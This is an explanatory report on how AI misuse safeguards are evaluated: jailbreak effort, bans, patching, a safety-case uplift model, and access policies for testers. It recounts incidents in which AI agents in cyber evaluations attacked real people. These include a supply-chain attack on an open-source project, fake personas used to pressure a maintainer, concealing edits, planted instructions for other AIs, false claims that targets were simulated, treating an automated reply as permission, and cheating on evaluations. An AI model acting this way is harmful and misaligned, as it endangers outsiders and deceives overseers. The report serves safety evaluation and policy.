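Flags are alerts that an attempt sets off in the developer's monitoring, and their number measures the attacker's risk of getting caught. Two jailbreaks may each take 10 hours to develop, but if one sets off three flags and the other 300, an attacker is much less likely to finish the second. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of flags set off by UK AISI's attacks on its biological safeguards.

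When an account is flagged, OpenAI may add monitoring, restrict access to certain capabilities, invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or suspend the account. With Astra, it also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. This complicates the measurement because testers whose accounts are exempt from enforcement may keep attacking the standard model, while a real attacker who had triggered the same flags would face a more cautious one.

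A count of bans means little without the time it takes to recover from each one. Twelve bans delay an attacker by only an hour if opening a new account takes five minutes, but they might end the attacker's project if the developer checks identity documents. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make results easier to compare if it included ban counts and recovery times.

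### From effort to risk

A developer still has to decide whether an estimate such as the earlier 76 hours is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a May 2025 paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a hypothetical developer could answer that. The developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. The threat is a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument goes through these steps:

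1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and plots answers obtained against time spent.
3. The developer adds the time lost to bans, after experts have adjusted it for illegal ways of getting a new account that the testers can't use.
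4. The developer accounts for patching. It retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so a real attacker may get only a few answers before a jailbreak stops working.
5. The developer combines the results into one curve for the time a novice would need to get a given number of answers.
6. An uplift model converts this curve into an estimate of added harm.

The test needs its own patching schedule because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in one afternoon, while an attacker midway through a months-long project can use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can also make several variations of each one found and give them to different red-teamers, to see how well patching works without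 waiting for more discoveries.

The uplift model calculates risk as:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a success. The chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The integral is simply the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the second case prints the unprotected model's success curve, but its definitions call for the curve with no assistant.)

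Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

An attacker who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them per day would spend *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected model. With the protected model, the attacker must spend a further *E*(*r*) days evading safeguards to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

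### The uplift model on small numbers

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year. Six last one month, three last three months and one lasts six months. Each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success with no AI assistant and 1 point with an unprotected assistant. A success causes $1 billion of damage, and the developer will accept at most $50 million of added expected damage a year.

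The expected number of successes a year is 0.042 with no assistant (6 × 0.2% + 3 × 0.6% + 1 × 1.2%) and 0.21 with the unprotected model.

Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours, and the 12 bans along the way add another 36. An attacker working 20 hours a week would need about half a month without bans and a month with them. Suppose also that patching forces the attacker to spend an hour repairing the jailbreak for every hour of useful work.

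| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.042 | – |
| Unprotected model | 0.210 | $168 million |
| Safeguards without bans or patching | 0.160 | $118 million |
| Safeguards with bans | 0.122 | $80 million |
| Safeguards with bans and patching | 0.067 | $25 million |

Only the last version is under the limit. Patching makes such a difference because it slows the attacker throughout the project. Without patching, the attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, which the most persistent attackers can easily manage.

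The table departs from the formula for the six people who give up after a month. They spend the whole month evading safeguards, so the formula would put their chance of success at zero, making them less dangerous with a protected assistant than with none. The table instead assumes that they give up on the assistant early and work without it.

The damage and the number of attempts are the weakest inputs, because they come from expert judgement about events that have rarely or never happened. If damage per success were $10 billion, every figure in the last column would be 10 times higher and no version would pass. But the *proportion* of added risk that the safeguards remove, about 85% in the last row, doesn't depend on either number, so the model is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a product is safe. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly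 uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

### Whether the red team stands in for real attackers

The argument depends on the red-teamers being more skilled on average than individual novices, at least as well resourced, and properly motivated. The developer in the paper hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards. It pays them a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors may not own shares in the company, since a shareholder would benefit if the model looked safe enough to release. A public bounty programme brings in more people. The testers may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets.

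These rules are sensible, and they matter a good deal to the result. In the example, if bored contractors took a month to do something a determined attacker could do in a week, the added damage before patching would be $143 million instead of $80 million. The bonus could also distort the work. Contractors who risk dismissal for low scores may prefer familiar attacks to a new idea that could take three months and fail. Contractors who want to be hired again may hesitate to embarrass the client, even if they own no shares in it.

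A more basic problem is that comparing the average red-teamer with the average user ignores how many users there are. Suppose each of 10 red-teamers has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 65%. If 10,000 curious users each have a 0.1% chance, about 10 will be expected to find one, and at least one almost certainly will. Each red-teamer is 100 times as likely to succeed as each user, but a user will probably find a jailbreak first. The paper proposes keeping the red team working after release and having it search for jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale. This works for public jailbreaks but not for one that a small group keeps to itself.

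Sharing also undermines the model's assumption that attempts are independent. The paper lists six such assumptions and describes some as false, but all as possible to make conservative. For example, the model assumes that attackers gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers per day, which is safe if the developer sets the number high enough. It is harder to make a safe assumption about the number of attempts. A well-known jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and doubling the attempts in the example would bring even the patched version up to the $50 million limit.

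Other choices in the paper make the estimate too high. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. Red-teamers also learn the score of each answer they submit, but an attacker might discover that an answer was wrong only after weeks of failed laboratory work. By the same reasoning, a developer can give testers more information than attackers have, provided it treats the result as an upper limit on the danger. The paper acknowledges that too many such choices could lead evaluators to "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

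The calculation does not cover well-resourced groups, so the developer has to show separately that helping novices is the only way its assistant could push risk over the limit. That would be difficult for a model like Mythos 5, because Anthropic was most concerned about the help the model could give to well-resourced actors.

### When a jailbreak appears after release

The developer in the paper promises to correct its deployment within a month if the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk took about three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

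The promise therefore works only for slow harms. The paper counts something as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, and leaves faster threats as an open problem. Cybersecurity already faces these faster threats. In one of OpenAI's capability tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit only raised the privileges of someone already on the machine, so it was not a complete attack, but a one-month response would be too slow for attacks developed at that speed. OpenAI has a rapid-response team working around the clock on new jailbreaks, which seems more suitable, though the team still has to learn about a jailbreak before it can respond.

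### UK AISI's five steps

The safety case is one way of carrying out a more general procedure that UK AISI published three months earlier in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The paper comes with a template with questions for developers.

| What UK AISI recommends | What the developer does in the example safety case |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom | Sets a limit on the harm added by helping novices |
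| Describe the planned safeguards | Lists refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily patching |
| Gather evidence that they are sufficient | Measures red-team effort and the cost of bans, then runs the uplift model |
| Plan regular reassessment | Keeps red teaming after release and promises to correct problems within a month |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough | Compares the estimated risk with the limit in a structured argument |

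The general procedure applies to more threats and is much easier to adopt, but it lets the developer decide how much evidence is enough. A company could follow all five steps, report a universal jailbreak after six hours and still conclude that its safeguards were adequate. The safety case makes that harder because the company has to set a limit and show the calculation, so outsiders can dispute a particular number. UK AISI also recommends having third parties gather or assess some of the evidence and review the final justification. Their involvement is especially valuable when so many inputs depend on judgement.

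### What happens as the jailbreak tax shrinks

If jailbroken answers are less accurate, an attacker who gets past the safeguards still makes slower progress, which the example above did not account for. If useful work slows in proportion to the loss of accuracy, the version with bans but no patching would add $44 million of expected damage a year with the average loss of about 33% that Zhu and colleagues measured for Haiku 4.5. That is under the $50 million limit. With the 7.7% loss for Opus 4.6, the stronger model, it would add $72 million and exceed the limit, even though the safeguards are just as hard to evade.

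Real projects won't slow down so proportionally. A wrong answer at a critical step could delay the attacker by months, while one the attacker notices immediately causes very little delay. A developer must also avoid counting the loss twice. In the example safety case, the red team already gets lower marks for answers that are less helpful than the unprotected model's, so the effort curve includes some or all of the tax.

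The paper's simulation of a sudden jailbreak assumes no jailbreak tax, since the assistant behaves afterwards as if it had no safeguards. This assumption could have seemed cautious in 2025, but AISI now reports that its universal jailbreaks extract prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. The assumption is therefore close to accurate and no longer gives the developer much of a safety margin. Protection then has to come almost entirely from the time it takes to find a jailbreak, the attacker's chance of being banned and how quickly the developer patches the jailbreak.

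OpenAI's severity ratings for Astra do account for the jailbreak tax. Testers first establish that a jailbreak gets prohibited help, then measure how much worse it makes the model at developing exploits. This is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. But a low rating may not last, because a jailbreak that impairs one model may work well on its successor. Developers would need to retest even low-rated jailbreaks on each new model before relying on poor answers in a safety case.

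## The dangers of running and sharing unprotected models

Most of the tests described so far require someone to run a version of the model that the public can't get. The tester could misuse that version, the model or details of its weaknesses could leak, or the model itself could do harm during a test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues discussed misuse and leaks, and thought companies could probably manage both with methods that other industries already use. Since then, most of the trouble has come from models acting on their own.

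### Misuse by a tester

A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to prepare a real attack. The simplest precaution is for the developer to host the model on its own servers and let testers query it through an application programming interface (API). Testers then can't copy the weights, but they can still misuse the model by asking harmful questions and keeping the answers.

Least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their task requires, offers more protection. Since developers can set classifiers separately for each subject, they can switch off the cyber classifiers for a team of hackers and leave the biology ones on. This hardly limits a cyber test, but restricting access can make surprising results harder to explain. If a team has only the helpful-only version and gets a low score, it can't check whether removing the refusals damaged the model, because it would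 need the ordinary version for comparison.

Developers can also keep an audit trail of who connected and what they did. The trail is hard to review because a red team's normal work consists of harmful requests, and a misuse monitor would flag all of them. Someone has to compare the log with the agreed test plan. Logging also lets the developer see the testers' questions. That is awkward for a government body whose questions about weapons may be sensitive, and the developer could train its next model to do well on them.

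### Leaks

Stolen weights are the most damaging leak because a developer can't recall them, whereas it can cancel a stolen login within minutes and usually patch a leaked jailbreak. The developer can guard against this by hosting the model for testers instead of giving them the weights, although Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the model's parameters. They suggest limiting that risk by giving such access through an API or on the developer's premises.

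A leak in April 2026 shows the value and limits of hosting. Unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third-party contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). SC Media, citing Bloomberg News, reports that a handful of people found the model's online location using a breach at the vendor and their knowledge of how Anthropic names its web addresses. They also tried other unreleased models. Anthropic said the breach had not spread beyond the vendor's environment. The intruders used the models, but nothing in these accounts suggests they got the weights. Mythos was a restricted product, not a red team's helpful-only model, but a contractor with weak security could expose either.

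Information about safeguards needs different protection, because testers have to read it to use it. Developers can send documents in encrypted form, keep the most sensitive ones in an on-site reading room, or give testers accounts that close automatically. Of these measures, time limits do the most harm to the quality of a test. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Reading about a safeguard takes less time than attacking it, so a developer could end access to the documents before access to the model.

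Some of what testers learn is never written down. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry an idea from one to another. Contracts can forbid disclosure, but evaluators will still remember what they learned, and banning them from working for competitors would shrink an already small pool of experts.

| Remedy | Danger it mainly reduces | What it costs the test |
|---|---|---|
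| Developer-hosted access | Theft of the weights | Some internal methods become slower or impossible |
| Least privilege | Misuse; leaks of unneeded material | Testers can't follow up surprising results |
| Logging | Misuse | Staff time; the developer sees the questions |
| Time limits | Leaks through old accounts | Shallower testing; no later replication |
| On-site work | Leaks of documents and model internals | Travel; testers may lose their own tools and computers |
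| Contracts | Deliberate disclosure | Less for outsiders to read and check |

All of these remedies also take up the developer's staff time, though this is a fairly small burden compared with missing a dangerous capability. But they restrict people, and only least privilege does much about a model that acts outside its instructions.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

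On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

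Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The agent submitted such code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent publicly offered to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it left behind.

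The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes independent runs, but some agents built on what earlier ones had left online. The other five models never acted outside their task in their 44 runs.

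AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

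AISI had already reported warning signs. In April, it said that an agent in one of its sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. A week before the alert, it reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI accepts that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

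AISI had opened the internet connection itself in July, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. At other evaluators, models reached the internet by accident. Anthropic found four incidents in tests built by one partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a few cases in which models took offensive actions in the real world because a connection had been left available by mistake. A rule against internet access is therefore not enough unless someone also checks that the connection is closed.

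### The pause and the new controls

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Evaluators now have to justify a connection, which used to be the default in cyber tests.
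- It introduced monitoring that watches each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, general network monitoring had raised the alarm only after three days.
- It changed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. This includes checking that each task has a solution by the intended route.

US agencies published similar advice two weeks later. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists ten practices aimed particularly at agents with reduced safeguards. The agencies advise operators to let an agent reach only approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor, and to decide in advance when to shut it down. Operators can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should check that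 the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work.

Closing the connection makes a test less realistic. If a model needs a tool it can't download, the test may underestimate what a real attacker could do with the model. An approved list is a reasonable compromise for software downloads, but July's agents made many of their attempts to do damage on GitHub, a legitimate site where programmers share code. Evaluators can avoid that problem by copying the tools into the sandbox beforehand or simulating the websites the model might need.

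By December, AISI was running its hardest cyber range with no internet connection. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models still succeeded in every run that finished, so at least in that test the restriction did not hide their ability. But a configuration mistake had again given the models more access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) traces it to a router that let them reach protected parts of the simulated network from the start. This made the result harder to interpret, but it put no outsider at risk because the range was offline. Evaluators will presumably keep making such mistakes, so they need at least two barriers between an unprotected model and the outside world.

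### Repeating the attack in simulation

Once AISI knew what to look for, it could test for the same behaviour without endangering anyone. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it built a simulation that included the open-source projects and developers a model might target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results, which AISI published on 28 September. With the cyber classifiers off, the models completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in these shares of runs:

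| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra used fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

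Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The habit of asking is encouraging because a human supervisor could have said no, but it offers little protection in long tasks where nobody is there to answer.

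The 29.2% is how often Astra completed an attack in a hacking exercise after the intended approach had failed. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely Astra is to attack someone during an ordinary task. It also excludes failed attacks, so a less skilled model would score lower even if it were equally willing to attack. The increase from GPT-5.5 to Astra may partly reflect greater ability and partly greater willingness.

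### Which version to use when testing what a model attempts

The Astra simulation tested what the model would do without being told to, which researchers call its propensity. Testing propensity calls for a different version of the model than testing capability.

For a propensity test, the evaluator should keep the model's ordinary training and remove only the external classifiers. The training is part of what is being tested, since it is supposed to make the model respect limits nobody has spelled out. A helpful-only model lacks some of that training, so if it attacked an outsider, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the ordinary model would have done the same. The classifiers should be off because they may stop the model before it shows what it would try.

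| Version | If it attacks an outsider | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | The missing training may be the cause | Some reassurance, but about a different model |
| Ordinary training, classifiers off | The training didn't prevent the attack | The model held back, or recognised the test |
| Ordinary training, classifiers on | Training and classifiers both failed | The classifiers may have blocked an attempt |

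AISI switched off the cyber classifiers for Astra, and for Mythos 5 in July, and apparently left both models' training alone. This was the right choice in both cases, though AISI designed the July test to measure capability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the cyber safeguards that ship with its general-release models were disabled, and it treats the transcripts as evidence about the model's alignment.

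The helpful-only and final versions of Mythos 5 behaved much alike in Anthropic's automated audit, so the difference between versions may be small. But the helpful-only version was less consistent about misuse, so an evaluator can't assume it is. One good reason to test a helpful-only model's propensities is to protect the people who run it. A biology team that gives such a model web search and research tools would want to know how it behaves when it gets stuck.

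### Whether these results describe the product

OpenAI wrote that the configurations in the summer's incidents at outside testers "did not reflect ordinary deployment", and AISI says the same about its own test. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, though it also called the behaviour important to study. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded similarly to AISI's December results, saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards.

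The developers are right that 29.2% is not the product's failure rate, but that rate depends partly on how often the model attempts something harmful. Suppose the classifiers stop 99% of attacks. In 100,000 runs like AISI's, about 63 attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol would get through, and about 292 by Astra. To keep Astra's number at 63, OpenAI would need classifiers that stop about 99.8% of attacks. A test with the classifiers on might record almost no attacks by either model, in which case OpenAI would not learn how much more it now depended on the classifiers.

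Models also run outside public products, and engineers who run one with its classifiers off normally use the same configuration as AISI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI concludes from the incidents that harm can come from agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people misusing public products. OpenAI accepts that for a model as capable as Astra, it has to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model, during development as well as after release.

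OpenAI has a stronger reply: its own alignment tests suggest the opposite. Its safety overview for Astra says the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true. Imagine 1,000 tasks, of which 990 are routine and 10 leave the model stuck. If the older model oversteps in 2% of the routine tasks and 6% of the others, it does so about 20 times. A newer model that oversteps in 1% of the routine tasks and 29% of the others does so about 13 times. A developer needs to know that the newer model oversteps less often overall but much more often when stuck.

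Evaluators could settle part of the argument by letting the classifiers record verdicts without blocking anything, as in the tests of separate layers. They could then report how often the model attempted an attack and how many of those attempts the classifiers would have stopped. The second figure would be slightly imprecise, because a model that was blocked might try something else.

### Models that think the targets are simulated

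The model may have thought none of it was real, which AISI calls the main limitation of the Astra results. In July, AISI also couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If a model attacks only because it thinks the victims aren't real, it might not do the same in real work.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the July evaluation as a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. Mythos 5 frequently argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports that editing the summary to make clear the target was a real person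 unconnected with the test did not reduce the attack rate. Mythos 5 never made the reverse mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real.

This makes the excuse much weaker. A model that was honestly confused should attack less when there is stronger evidence that the victim is real, and should sometimes hold back just in case. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their experiments were also simulations, so Mythos 5 may have had some reason to suspect this even after the summaries were edited.

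Anthropic reran the July transcript from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only to runs that reach that point, and most of the original runs never did.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation. A replay can't easily separate the two, because a model that recognises the test and behaves well produces the same transcript as one that would behave well anywhere. Low attack rates in these tests are therefore weaker evidence than high ones.

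## Who is given which version, and under what rules

In the US and the UK, outside testers get unprotected models through voluntary agreements with developers, so the version they receive depends on who they are and what the developer will agree to.

### What each kind of tester receives

Government institutes generally have the widest choice of model versions. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Evaluators from other government agencies can take part. CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it doesn't specify how often, which developers do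 so or which safeguards they remove.

As in Anthropic's programme, bug-bounty participants usually attack the protected system, which suits their task of finding out whether the safeguards hold.

Academics can usually test only the public product or open-weight models. To measure the jailbreak tax, Nikolić and colleagues had to make models refuse harmless questions. Zhu and colleagues, working at Anthropic, could also use a helpful-only model.

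Private evaluators' access varies most. The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives the fullest comparison, based on company documents and a survey. For each company, it gives the deepest access that any outside tester had:

| Developer and model | Least protected version shared | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
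|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks | OpenAI, for work done before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with filters disabled | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind, whose staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over five weeks | Evaluators, after company review |
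| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | Evaluators, once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No external testing mentioned | – | – |

xAI and Z.ai reported giving evaluators more access than Google DeepMind did. But xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask the evaluators what they tested or how well.

Under OpenAI's publication terms, evaluators can publish independent tests of a released model without approval, but they need approval to publish work done before release because a confidentiality agreement covers it. An evaluator who used a helpful-only GPT-5 before release therefore had less freedom to report the results than someone who tested the public product.

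### Results from an unnamed version

The index entries are hard to interpret because "helpful-only or base model" is a single survey answer. A low score could mean different things depending on which model the tester had.

The answers also describe the most access that any tester received. OpenAI named nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5, and perhaps only one or two had the helpful-only version. If one of the nine reported that the model gave little help with a biological weapon, a reader would need to know whether that organisation's version could refuse.

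Many reports describe a version by its stage of training. For Sonnet 4.5, the index lists an "early snapshot" for UK AISI and a "pre-deployment snapshot" for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. From these labels, the reader can tell roughly when the developer saved the model but not which protections it had. The protections matter because both organisations were testing for misaligned behaviour, and good behaviour from a helpful-only snapshot would be weak evidence about the released model.

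System cards became clearer in 2026 about which version was tested, though not consistently. Anthropic's June card names the version used in most of its own tests, but for UK AISI's tests on simulated networks it refers to "early checkpoints", which doesn't identify the version. Adding one line per test with the training stage and the safeguards in force would fix this with almost no effort and no obvious security risk.

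### The EU Code and AEF-1

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are complying with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been proven comparably safe or the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

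The summary's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients, written reasoning and "model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The last example seems to cover a helpful-only model if the developer already has one for internal tests. But if the developer's least protected version still has its refusal training, the clause may not require the developer to train one without it.

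The timing of the duty is also debatable. Charnock and colleagues trace the wording about the fewest mitigations to Measure 3.5, which concerns monitoring after release. They infer that signatories probably have to provide the same versions for full risk assessments too, because the security risks and costs are similar. This is reasonable, and the case for access before release is if anything stronger, since the developer can still change its plans. But a developer could dispute this interpretation.

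The Code also calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so this part of the Code can bring developers who have fallen behind up to the industry's standard but won't do much to raise that standard.

Signatories also agree not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the index that they kept neither, and Anthropic uses settings that prevent storage. This protects secret test questions, but the incidents of summer 2026 made the drawback obvious. A developer that can't look at a test can't notice that an agent has started attacking strangers, so the evaluator has to do all the monitoring. An automatic monitor that raises an alarm without keeping the text might be a sensible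 compromise.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. One condition is enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. The forum also recommends giving evaluators relevant system prompts, training information, internal results and known vulnerabilities, as well as fine-tuning access if customers have it.

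This approach sensibly ties access to the evaluator's question. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how much access is enough, and under a voluntary agreement the developer can refuse to provide it. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can only decline the job or accept a narrower question.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that would make the Code's wording more concrete. Each level adds to the one before it:

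| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, written reasoning, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | Detailed methods of internal evaluations | Full internal reports, contents of datasets, filter thresholds |
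| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or when release depends on the result |
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The lowest access level includes helpful-only variants. On this reading, a signatory that gives evaluators only the ordinary product falls below the Code's minimum, even for a minor update.

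Going by the 2025 index, OpenAI met AL1's requirement for versions but not its requirement for the amount of time, since three weeks is only 15 business days. Google DeepMind fell short on versions because it disabled only the filters. By its own account, xAI met both requirements.

Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so at most five business days compared with the Code's 20. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought, based on public information, that no frontier company had given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer suggests there may already have been an exception. The four organisations that red-teamed GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 had more than a month.

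A longer test takes more staff time, and the developer may keep training the model while it runs. The version tested at the start of the 20 days could then differ a good deal from the one released at the end. Deeper access can make up for some of the time lost in a shorter test. For example, an evaluator who can read log-probabilities needs fewer samples to estimate how often a model gives a certain answer. But deeper access can't replace the weeks needed to design a new test.

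### Washington's role in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the federal government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. This maximum is about as long as the Code's minimum of 20 business days. An earlier draft of the order reportedly had 90 days. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the tests or when companies would start using it.

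In the same month as the order, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally.

The pause had not ended by November. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

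Some work has still come out through a partner, Scale AI. In October, it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 models on it. The benchmark is useful, but it can't replace the centre's own findings on unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which outsiders can't reproduce.

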